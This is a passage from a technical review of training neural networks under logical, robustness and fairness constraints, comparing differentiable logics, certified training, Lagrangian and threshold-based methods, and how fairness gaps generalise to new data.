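Digit accuracy does not show whether a network follows its rules. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) measured both accuracy and how well networks followed their rules, using images of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The rules encode similarity between classes. For instance, if the network gives "car" a probability of at least 10%, it must rate "truck" at least as probable as "dog".

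| Training | Clothes: accuracy | Clothes: rule obeyed | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 77.6% | 84.3% | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Reichenbach | 76.8% | 92.6% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Reichenbach, squared inputs | 76.9% | 95.9% | 78.3% | 90.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6% | 97.3% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
| Gödel | 63.5% | 91.3% | 77.7% | 81.6% |

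On clothes, the Łukasiewicz network satisfied the rule most often but lost 13 points of accuracy. The version with squared inputs best balances the two. It replaces $a$ and $b$ with their squares in the Reichenbach formula and takes the square root of the result. At $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, its gradient is about 20 times as large for the premise as for the conclusion. Networks trained with it may therefore satisfy the rule often partly because they learn not to give the first class a 10% probability. Flinkow and colleagues did not count how often the premise held, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

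The weight on the logical loss also complicates the ranking of the logics. The researchers chose the weight separately for each logic after trying many values, and on CIFAR-10 it ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for one of the fuzzy logics. They warn that a poorly chosen weight can make a bad logic look better than a good one.

Newer comparisons also favour the product logic over Łukasiewicz and Gödel. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), it was generally the best fuzzy logic, though exact probabilities did better. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to read digits from pairs of images labelled with the digits' sum. The networks read 91.7% of digits correctly with the product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. These experiments mainly compare versions of "and", so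 they are little help in choosing a version of "if".

### Satisfying a rule without learning it

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a test that distinguishes the two ways of obeying a rule. They removed the labels from all the sixes in a set of handwritten digits and gave the network a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network could obey the rule by learning to recognise sixes or by no longer classifying the rotated images as nines. Takemura and Inoue later repeated the test with other methods. The table gives percentages of the test images of sixes.

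| Method | Li: rotated six not read as 9 | Li: six recognised | Takemura: rotated six not read as 9 | Takemura: six recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4 | 0 | 33.0 | 0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| DL2 | 91.3 | 0 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' method | 49.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0 |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | – | – | 77.7 | 92.3 |

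When trained with semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on at least 97% of sixes but recognised none of them. Someone who checked only whether it satisfied the rule would have judged the training successful.

Li and colleagues weight the two ways of satisfying the rule and learn the weights during training. In their own experiment the network then recognised 97.7% of sixes, but in the rerun it recognised none. A difference in the training set-up could explain this, but would mean the method is fragile. Takemura and Inoue's method encodes the rules as a matrix, with one network output for each elementary statement. It recognised 92.3% of sixes, but only 65.6% of nines when they hid the nines instead. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of sixes and 96.2% of nines.

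The imbalance in a single example is only part of the cause. He, Dai and Li (2022) point out in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that examples to which a rule does not apply also push its premise down. For a harmless request with $a=0.01$ and $b=0.01$, the Reichenbach value is 0.99, so the loss is almost zero, but the downward push on $a$ is still 0.99. In a batch with 99 such requests and one with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, the total push on the raw scores to lower $a$ is about 22 times as strong as the push to raise $b$. In their demonstration, a network that had correctly identified blue objects stopped predicting blue altogether after training on the rule "if blue, then a circle".

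They propose either ignoring examples with a small loss or squaring each loss so that small ones have little influence. They tested both remedies on photographs arranged as addition sums, with eight labelled photographs per class. Accuracy was 19% with the Reichenbach loss, 73% with semantic loss and 85% with either remedy. On a second task, with weaker rules about classes and superclasses, the methods differed by less than 3 points.

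The gap between 19% and 73% is surprising because semantic loss and Reichenbach start from the same formula for a single rule. The logarithm probably explains it. Semantic loss uses $-\log s$, where $s$ is the degree of truth, which multiplies the gradient by $1/s$, or 10 when $s=0.1$. He and colleagues based the Reichenbach loss on $-\log(1+s)$, which gives badly violated examples at most twice the weight of satisfied ones. Semantic loss therefore already includes a mild form of their remedy.

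### The right answer from the wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy every rule, premise and conclusion included, while learning the wrong meanings for the concepts in them. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) describe such shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as unintended optima of the training objective, so better optimisation does not remove them.

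Takemura and Inoue tested a case with digits from 0 to 4. The network was trained on pairs of images with their sums, but only four kinds of pair: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. These sums fix the meaning of 0 and 1 but not of the other digits. A network that classifies 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 gets every sum right, and so does one that classifies them as 4, 1 and 2.

The two best methods reached a digit accuracy of 41.1%. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the test images of these five digits, so a network that read every 0 and 1 correctly and got every 2, 3 and 4 wrong would score almost the same. Semantic loss scored 19.1%, which a network could get by giving the same answer for every image. Such a network would get most of the sums wrong, so failed training is a more likely explanation than a shortcut, though Takemura and Inoue count this as a shortcut too.

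Adding the sum 0+2=2 leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP, one of the two best methods, then rose to 97.4%. The other, Takemura and Inoue's own, reached only 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Ruling out the wrong readings is therefore necessary, but it does not guarantee that training finds the right one.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that accuracy on the sums cannot reveal the problem, because correct and faulty networks score equally well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines the rules before training, searching for every assignment of meanings that satisfies them and checking whether there is only one. Symmetries are a warning sign, because if swapping two concepts leaves all the rules satisfied, training does not favor the intended meaning over the swapped one.

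### Rules about every nearby input

The rules so far applied to the examples in a dataset. A robustness rule must also hold for inputs near them: a classifier's decision must stay the same for every small change to an input, such as any change of up to 1% in each pixel. One approach is to search for violations. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly alters an input to break the rule as badly as possible, then updates the network on the result. But a failed search does not prove that no violation exists.

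Certified training instead calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs for all allowed changes to the input. This range gives a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the lower bound is positive, no allowed change can alter the decision. Training minimises the ordinary loss at this worst-case bound, which makes that loss an upper-bound surrogate. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the bound proves robust.

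Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value through the network layer by layer. This is fast but ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but subtracting one interval from the other gives a range from −2 to 2.

Linear relaxations keep these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines, so in this example they give exactly 0. They only have to approximate where a neuron bends. The common ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

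$$\lambda z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\lambda\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Training with intervals often gave higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. This result is known as the paradox of certified training, because one would expect tighter bounds, which overstate the danger less, to produce better networks. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), intervals also gave higher accuracy on unaltered inputs than more precise methods such as DeepPoly.

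*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) attributes this to two other properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. DeepPoly's bounds are not continuous. Its lower line uses either $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=1$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. If $z$ lies between −1 and 0.99, the lower line is 0 everywhere. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1.01, the line is $z$ itself, which goes down to −1. A tiny change in the network's weights can thus make the bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds change continuously. Sensitivity concerns how irregularly the loss reacts to changes in the weights, and a very sensitive loss tends to have many poor local minima. Jovanović et al. also tried to repair existing relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

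The result resembles the trade-off over a sigmoid's sharpness, where a closer approximation can also be harder to train on. In response, several methods from 2023 and 2024 kept intervals but deliberately made them too narrow during training. The narrowed intervals no longer give valid bounds, so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. These methods became the state of the art. Gaussian loss smoothing instead keeps the tight relaxations and averages the loss over small random changes to the network's weights. The average varies smoothly even where the original loss jumps, so gradient descent can use it.

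Valid bounds can still be far from the true value. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) cites evidence that even the best convex relaxations give only very loose upper bounds on the errors that small input changes can cause in a trained network. A network with low certified accuracy may therefore be fragile, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

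## Can training use a surrogate and still enforce the original constraint?

Training needs a surrogate to compute the gradient, but a program can check the original constraint directly by counting the model's decisions. That count can then determine how much weight the constraint gets in training.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the limit

A fixed penalty weight leaves out the check altogether. Suppose a company wants at most 1% harmful answers and can train three versions of a chatbot:

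| Version | Unhelpful answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% |
| B | 18% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 0% |

B is the most helpful version that meets the limit. Training with a penalty minimises the share of unhelpful answers plus $c$ times the share of harmful ones. In percentage points, this total is $10+4c$ for A, $18+c$ for B and 20 for C. B's total is lower than A's only if $c$ is above 2.67, and lower than C's only if $c$ is below 2, so no value of $c$ gives B the lowest total.

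On a graph of the two shares, B lies slightly above the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an engineer cannot check whether the trade-off curve bulges this way near the limit without first solving the constrained problem. If the loss and the constraint are convex, there is no bulge and a suitable weight normally exists, but someone still has to find it. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. It took seven training runs to find a weight that came within a percentage point of this target, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one.

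They also answer the usual defences of penalties. Penalties are easy to code, but multipliers fit into the same training code and lengthened runs by only about 5% in one test and 2% in another. Penalties often give acceptable trade-offs, but these can still break a strict limit. Multipliers can oscillate, but the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and its weight is hard to choose. With either method, a constraint that holds in training may fail on new data.

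The reply about oscillation is the least convincing, because a run with a multiplier may not settle at all, while a run with a fixed weight usually settles on one model that the engineer can measure.

### Letting the count set the multiplier

An ordinary multiplier has another weakness when the constraint is a rate. If the surrogate determines both the multiplier and the gradient, training enforces the limit on the surrogate instead of on the actual rate.

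Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 0.05. The current gap is 0.04 according to the surrogate, but 0.12 when the decisions are counted. With a step size of 10, the ordinary update uses the surrogate and changes the multiplier by $10\times(0.04-0.05)=-0.1$. This weakens the fairness penalty, although the real gap is more than twice the limit. An update based on the count would instead raise the multiplier by $10\times(0.12-0.05)=0.7$.

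Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, call this second arrangement the proxy-Lagrangian. In its simplest form, training alternates between updating the model's parameters using the gradient of $L(\theta)+\lambda\,\tilde g(\theta)$, where $\tilde g$ is the surrogate, and updating the multiplier $\lambda$ as usual with the counted value $g$. The multiplier keeps rising until the real constraint holds, regardless of the surrogate's value.

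A rising multiplier helps only if lowering the surrogate also lowers the real gap and training can push the surrogate well past its nominal limit. In the example, the real gap might reach 0.05 only when the surrogate gap is −0.03. A surrogate for the signed gap allows this, but one for the absolute gap pulls that gap back to zero. This matters in practice because the fairest classifiers that SearchFair found for CelebA had linear gaps of about 0.4. Splitting the absolute limit into two signed constraints, each with its own multiplier, avoids the problem.

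### Why the guarantee is for a mixture

In the chatbot example, training with a multiplier $\lambda$ cannot find version B either. While $\lambda$ is below 2.5, A has the lowest combined objective, but A exceeds the limit by 3 percentage points, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 2.5, C has the lowest combined objective. C is 1 percentage point below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls again, and training keeps switching between A and C indefinitely.

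But A raises the multiplier three times as fast as C lowers it, so over time training selects A in a quarter of the steps and C in three quarters. If the company answers each request with A or C at random in these proportions, 1% of the answers are harmful and 17.5% are unhelpful. This mixture meets the limit and is slightly more helpful than B.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer to damp the multiplier's oscillation, which can make training settle on a single model, but this assumes the constraints are differentiable. Cotter and colleagues let the multiplier oscillate and prove a guarantee for a mixture of the models produced during training.

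Their guaranteed version replaces the separate multipliers with weights that sum to 1. Let $\lambda_0$ be the weight on the ordinary loss and $\lambda_i$ the weight on constraint $i$. The model's parameters follow the gradient of

$$\lambda_0 L(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,[\tilde g_i(\theta)-\kappa_i]$$

while the weights move so as to increase

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,[g_i(\theta)-\kappa_i]$$

The second expression does not include the loss, so weight on the loss adds nothing to it. The weights therefore shift towards the loss only when the original constraints hold.

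The rule for updating the weights has a property called low swap regret. Over $T$ steps, moving all the weight on the loss to constraint $i$ would have raised the average of the second expression by at most a small $\epsilon$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_0^{(t)}\,[g_i(\theta_t)-\kappa_i]\le\epsilon$$

We can now choose each saved model $\theta_t$ with probability proportional to $\lambda_0^{(t)}$. Dividing both sides by the average weight on the loss, $\bar\lambda_0$, shows that this mixture exceeds limit $i$ by at most $\epsilon/\bar\lambda_0$ on average.

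Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. With two constraints, 10,000 steps and exact counts, $\epsilon$ is about 0.036. If the loss received half the weight on average, the mixture may exceed a limit by 7 percentage points, which is more than the limit in the example above.

The bound is also useful only if $\bar\lambda_0$ is not tiny. The theorem ensures this under three conditions: the surrogate must be an upper bound, each model update must come close to the best possible one, and some model must satisfy the surrogate constraints by a margin. A surrogate value of 0.04 for a real gap of 0.12 violates the first condition. Nobody can verify the second for a neural network. The third rules out the hinge surrogate when the constraint limits the acceptance gap in both directions, because no classifier satisfies both hinge bounds unless the allowed gap is at least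 1.

The theorem compares the mixture's accuracy with that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. It therefore guarantees no more accuracy than training with the surrogate throughout, and only the experiments can show an advantage.

A mixture of thousands of saved models would be unwieldy. Cotter and colleagues reduce it by solving a linear program for the probabilities that minimize average loss while meeting every constraint on average. For $m$ constraints, an optimal solution needs at most $m+1$ models. The chatbot example has one constraint and needs two models.

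Even a small mixture is harder to test than a single model, and it can give two identical loan applicants different answers. It can also hide large violations. If one model favours group A by 20 points and another favours group B by 20 points, an even mixture has no gap on average, but an engineer who draws one of the two at random and deploys it for everyone gets a 20-point gap. No single model taken from the training run is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

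### What the experiments found

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with a linear model. Among people with high incomes, the classifier had to accept women, men, Black people and white people at a rate at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives these ratios on test data for mixtures that the linear program reduced to three models.

| Training | Error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
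|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for model and multipliers | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for model, count for multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

The count-based version raised the ratio for Black people by 13 percentage points without increasing the error. It met the 95% limit on the training data but narrowly missed it for two groups on the test data. When the hinge was used for both purposes, the classifier overcorrected and made more errors.

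Cotter and colleagues attribute the overcorrection to hinge constraints that were too strict. No model could have satisfied the constraints as they describe them. Women and men together make up the whole dataset, so the constraints for the two groups require the underestimate of the overall rate to be at least 95% of the overestimate. With the hinge, the overestimate exceeds the underestimate by at least 1 at every score, so the underestimate would have to be at least 19, but it cannot exceed 1. Multipliers that depend on unsatisfiable constraints keep growing, which would explain the overcorrection.

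In their longer paper on rate constraints, Cotter and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven tasks. Three used public data (Bank Marketing, Adult and COMPAS), and the other four came from Google. One Google classifier had to recognise listings of the same business, with a recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries. Another had to identify queries that call for a map, without being less accurate than the existing system in any of ten regions. A third filtered out irrelevant search results, and in each region it could lose at most 5% of the old system's correct decisions.

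Each cell gives the error rate on test data in per cent, followed by the worst violation of any constraint in percentage points.

| Task | No constraint | Hinge throughout, mixture | Count for multipliers, mixture | Count for multipliers, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.4; 1.5 | 9.5; none | 9.5; 0.2 | 9.5; none |
| Adult | 14.3; 5.6 | 14.4; 0.3 | 14.3; 5.6 | 14.3; none |
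| COMPAS | 31.1; 10.8 | 36.8; 2.8 | 31.7; 1.1 | 31.0; none |
| Business listings | 15.2; 23.6 | 25.4; 2.8 | 19.8; 9.0 | 20.5; 7.5 |
| Map queries | 31.0; 3.2 | 31.2; 3.1 | 30.0; 1.8 | 31.0; 2.3 |
| Search filter | 27.6; 32.3 | 33.7; none | 32.4; 1.3 | 31.9; 1.4 |

(The seventh task required a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of expert-labelled examples. All the methods roughly met it, with similar test errors.)

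The third column uses the weight updates from the theorem. The last column uses the simple multiplier update, which has no guarantee, and a single model from the training run. The researchers chose that model by ranking all the saved models by training error and by worst violation, then picking the one whose poorer rank was best.

For COMPAS and map queries, the count-based mixture had a lower error and a smaller violation than the hinge mixture. For business listings, it made far fewer errors but violated the constraints by 9 points, compared with 3 for the hinge mixture. The hinge's strictness helps here because it leaves a margin for differences between training and test data. On Adult, the theoretically preferred mixture did no better than unconstrained training, but only 179 people in the test set were both Black and in the high-income class.

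Surprisingly, the single model met the constraints on all three public datasets, with almost the same error as unconstrained training. For business listings and the search filter, it violated the constraints about as much as the count-based mixture. So these experiments give little reason to use a mixture, which is less convenient than a single model.

Choosing among the saved models matters. During training on COMPAS, the error and the violations kept oscillating. The last model from the hinge method had a higher error than the unconstrained model (32.3% against 31.1%), and its violation was still 10 points.

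Cotter and colleagues call the practical advantage of the count-based approach inconclusive in one part of their paper but say in another that it generally helps. The training results support the more positive view. With the simple update, the count-based mixture had a lower training error than the hinge mixture on six of the seven tasks, and its violation was never larger. The test results are less clear because lower errors often came with larger violations. They still advise against using the surrogate for both purposes, since the count-based update is hardly more complicated.

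### Searching for the weight

SearchFair goes back to a penalty, but uses the real gap to choose its weight. Lohaus and colleagues minimise

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\tilde g(\theta)+\beta\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $\tilde g$ is a convex surrogate for the signed gap and $\Omega$ is a regularisation term. With $\lambda=0$, the classifier might favour group A by 20 points. With a large $\lambda$, it might favour group B by 10 points. If the gap changes continuously in between, some weight must make it zero. One can find such a weight by halving the interval repeatedly: train with the middle weight, count the decisions, and keep the half in which the gap changes sign. Ten halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

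Lohaus and colleagues prove that the gap does change continuously under certain conditions. The most restrictive is that the whole objective must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It then has exactly one minimum, which moves gradually as $\lambda$ changes. The theorem also assumes that almost nobody's score lies exactly on the threshold. The result is for the whole population, so the gap in a finite dataset still moves in small steps.

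Here the surrogate only has to move the classifier from one side of zero to the other. Its value at the solution is irrelevant.

The argument fails for a neural network because the best model can jump as the weight changes, just as the chatbot jumps from A to C at $c=2.5$. The gap can then change sign without passing through zero. Testing each weight also requires a new training run, and with several constraints the engineer has to search over several weights at once.

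### Making the threshold part of the model

Moving the decision threshold is enough to enforce some constraints. Suppose a face classifier may wrongly report glasses in at most 1% of the photographs without them. An engineer can sort those photographs by score and place the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This works for any model, as long as no two photographs have the same score.

Kumar and colleagues use this fact during training. They treat the threshold $t$ as a function of the parameters, $t=h(\theta)$, and train the model to miss as few true cases as possible at that threshold. A change in the parameters then has a direct effect on the scores and an indirect effect through the threshold. Nobody can write down $h$, but its derivative follows from the requirement that the false positive rate stay constant. If $s_i$ are the scores of the negative examples and a sigmoid replaces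 the indicators, the derivative works out as

$$\nabla h(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nabla s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\sigma'\bigl(\tau(s_i-t)\bigr)$$

This is an average over the negative examples, weighted most heavily toward those near the threshold. If a training step raises their scores by 0.1, the threshold also has to rise by 0.1, and positive examples that were just above it fall below. The method therefore raises the scores of positive examples relative to those of negative examples near the threshold.

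Because the derivative comes from a surrogate, the threshold slowly drifts from the value that meets the real constraint. Kumar and colleagues periodically correct it by counting. In their main experiment, they did this every 1,000 batches, using the next 5,120 photographs.

They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling or black hair in CelebA photographs and compared three methods at fixed false positive rates. The table shows the percentage of true cases missed, averaged over six attributes.

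| False positive rate | Ordinary training | Multipliers based on counts | Threshold as a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 47.9 | 44.6 |
| 2% | 39.6 | 36.3 | 34.4 |
| 5% | 24.4 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

The implicit threshold beat the multiplier method in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The surrogates may account for part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues used a sigmoid for the implicit threshold and chose its sharpness on validation data, but they ran the multiplier method, from a software library that Cotter and others built, with the unbounded log-sigmoid.

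The method works only when adjusting thresholds can satisfy the constraint. Demographic parity meets this condition if each group has its own threshold. Kumar and colleagues give the formula for this case, but their main experiments concern error rates.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

If thresholds can enforce the constraint, an engineer may not need a surrogate for it. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed training a model without a fairness constraint and then giving each group its own threshold. Choosing the thresholds takes only sorting and counting.

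Of the eight applicants from earlier, group A has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group B has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Depending on the threshold, the bank accepts 0%, 75% or 100% of group A and 0%, 25% or 100% of group B. The rates are equal only if it accepts everyone or no one. To accept 75% of both groups, it has to choose at random, accepting each of the three tied applicants in group B with a probability of two thirds.

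Ties are rare in large datasets, so demographic parity seldom requires much randomness. Equalised odds is more demanding because it requires equal acceptance rates both among people who would repay and among those who would default. Moving one threshold changes both rates, so two groups can usually match on both only if the bank picks at random between thresholds in at least one group. The better-predicted group also has to give up some accuracy to match the other.

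A small tolerance can remove the need for randomness. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give a linear program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any allowed difference, and use it to test whether the more elaborate methods of the intervening years were better.

Earlier comparisons often required exact equality from threshold adjustment while allowing other methods some slack. They also started from different underlying models, so a method could win because its scores were better, not because it handled fairness better. To correct for these flaws, Cruz and Hardt reverse the adjustment, which they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and choose new thresholds for each group purely for accuracy, to measure how accurate its scores are without the constraint.

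Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, 1,000 for each of 11 comparisons on six datasets. Five datasets came from a US census survey, covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending. The models included boosted decision trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and combined with five fairness methods. One of these, FairGBM, trains boosted trees with a proxy-Lagrangian. For each comparison, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to every level of tolerance.

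At every level, this one adjusted model matched or beat all the others on test data, within the margin of error. On the income task, the most accurate model started with a 38-percentage-point difference between racial groups. The strongest of the other methods were FairGBM and repeatedly retraining the model with new weights, which took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

On three of the five census tasks, though, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores. According to Cruz and Hardt, such methods help by finding more accurate scores, which threshold adjustment can then use.

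Theory suggests this result when the scores are close to the best possible predictions, because Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that threshold adjustment is then close to optimal. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on census tables. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where ordinary training may leave more room for improvement. The CelebA experiment of Kumar and colleagues gives some support for this. At a false positive rate of 1%, ordinary training followed by threshold adjustment missed 50.3% of true cases, compared with 44.6% when the training took the threshold into account. That experiment used one small network and a different constraint, so it does not contradict the census results.

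Separate thresholds also require the decision-maker to know each person's group. A lender may not have this information or may not be allowed to use it. Race was one of the features in the census data, so the study does not show which method would be best when the group is unknown. If a requirement covers both race and sex, the lender needs a threshold for every combination, and some combinations may contain few people.

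The method's main requirement is a score to which it can apply a threshold. A chatbot's refusal results from many successive word choices, so there is no single number to adjust. A company can add a filter that scores each finished answer and blocks those above a threshold. It can then adjust the threshold until the filter blocks the desired share of answers, but this doesn't change what the chatbot writes.

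## Does a constraint met in training hold on new data?

Counting decisions removes the surrogate gap only for the people in the training data. A classifier can accept exactly 30% of men and 30% of women in that data and still accept men and women at different rates among next year's applicants. Part of the difference is chance, because every sample differs from the population. The rest is overfitting, because training can equalise acceptance rates for the particular people in the data in ways that do not carry over to others. Tight constraints add to the risk by leaving many scores close to the threshold.

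### How precisely can a sample measure a gap?

Suppose the test data contain 500 people from each group, and the classifier accepts about 30% of each. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\cdot0.7}{500}+\frac{0.3\cdot0.7}{500}}\approx0.057$$

A measured gap of 0.02 is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere between −0.037 and 0.077, so it does not show that the true gap is within the limit of 0.05. Showing that would take a margin of 0.03, which requires about 1,800 people per group. Adding data from only one group is not enough, because with 500 people in one group and a million in the other, the margin is still 0.040.

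This calculation assumes that the 1,000 people played no part in choosing the classifier. On training data the true gap can be further from the measured one. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, bound the expected difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the training data. If the training set has $n$ people, with $n_0$ and $n_1$ in the two groups, one version of their bound is

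$$\sqrt{\frac n2\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2 I}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the trained model and the training data, a measure of how much the model depends on the particular people in the sample. For 1,000 people in two equal groups, the bound is $0.09\sqrt I$. If the groups have 900 and 100 members, it rises to $0.24\sqrt I$. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a gap measured in training carries over to new data if the model does not adapt too closely to the sample and neither group is a very small share of the population.

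### Why a network that fits every label looks fair

Large neural networks can often fit every label in their training data. The training error rate is then zero for every group, so a penalty on the difference between groups' error rates is also zero, even if the network makes many more errors for one group than for another on new data.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied this effect with MinDiff, a fairness method in Google's TensorFlow. MinDiff adds a smooth penalty on the distance between two groups' output distributions, measured here among people whose true label is positive. If the network gives all of them an output close to 1, the distributions coincide and the penalty vanishes.

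They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks miss a far larger share of blond men than of blond women. The table gives the difference between the two miss rates on test data, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The MinDiff results use the highest weight tested.

| Network width | Can fit all training labels? | Without MinDiff | With MinDiff |
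|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | no | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | no | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

A wide network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and its training gap fell to zero at the same point. A narrow network's training gap stayed positive, so MinDiff could keep reducing it.

The test results fit this explanation less well. The network of width 19 can fit all the labels and the network of width 9 cannot, yet MinDiff helped the narrower one no more than the wider one. Only the narrowest network improved a lot, and its gap has a margin of error of 5.9 points across runs. The results on the second dataset, Waterbirds, are clearer. Its images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. MinDiff greatly reduced the gap between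 backgrounds for narrow models but had no effect on wide ones.

Demographic parity differs because it compares decisions, not errors. On the Adult data, a network that fits every label still has a gap of 20 points between men and women, so a parity penalty remains active. A flexible network can still overfit, because it can satisfy both the labels and the penalty as far as possible by changing its decisions about a few individuals, without learning a fairer general rule. On the COMPAS data, Laakom and colleagues found that parity penalties produced larger gaps in testing than in training, especially when training data were scarce. For some penalties, the difference between the test and training gaps was twice as large as without a penalty.

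### Chest X-rays and faces

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested fairness penalties on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions, in percentage points.

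| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Difference in average loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalised odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Ratio of positive rates | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that large networks overfit fairness penalties, which can even make them less fair. I think the validation results weaken this conclusion. The networks had not trained on the roughly 45,000 X-rays in the validation set either, and no gap there was much above 1 point. The test set had only 234 X-rays, about 105 of them from women, so its AUCs are imprecise. Radiologists labelled the test set by hand, so its labels may also differ from those used in training. The training results are more informative because they show a gap of only 0.2 points without any penalty, which left the penalties very little to correct.

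The face-recognition experiment is stronger evidence. The standard network recognised men more accurately than women, so the researchers changed the loss to separate women's faces more widely from each other. On new photographs of people from the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of 1,000 other people, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1. The fairness gain did not carry over to new people, so a developer who will deploy a system on people outside the training data needs to test it on such people.

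The same model also became less fair across racial groups. On a separate dataset with race labels, its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which the standard model recognised worst, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces, which it recognised best. The gap between these groups grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points. In the X-ray experiment, the penalty on average losses reduced the AUC gap between men and women for one lung condition from 8.8 to 1.6 points, but the differences between age groups increased.

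Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. People with similar features tend to receive similar scores, so moving the decision boundary to help one group can change the decisions for a cluster of people who share some other attribute. Adding constraints for age and race would address the groups the engineer thought of, but each added group is smaller and so harder to measure.

### Regularisation and last-layer tuning

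There is still no standard way to train deep networks under constraints, as Kliachkin and colleagues noted in 2025, but several remedies have helped in experiments.

One is to stop the network from fitting every label. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with early stopping, which ends training once the loss on validation data starts to rise, and with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. They also tried flooding, which replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with

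$$|L-b|+b$$

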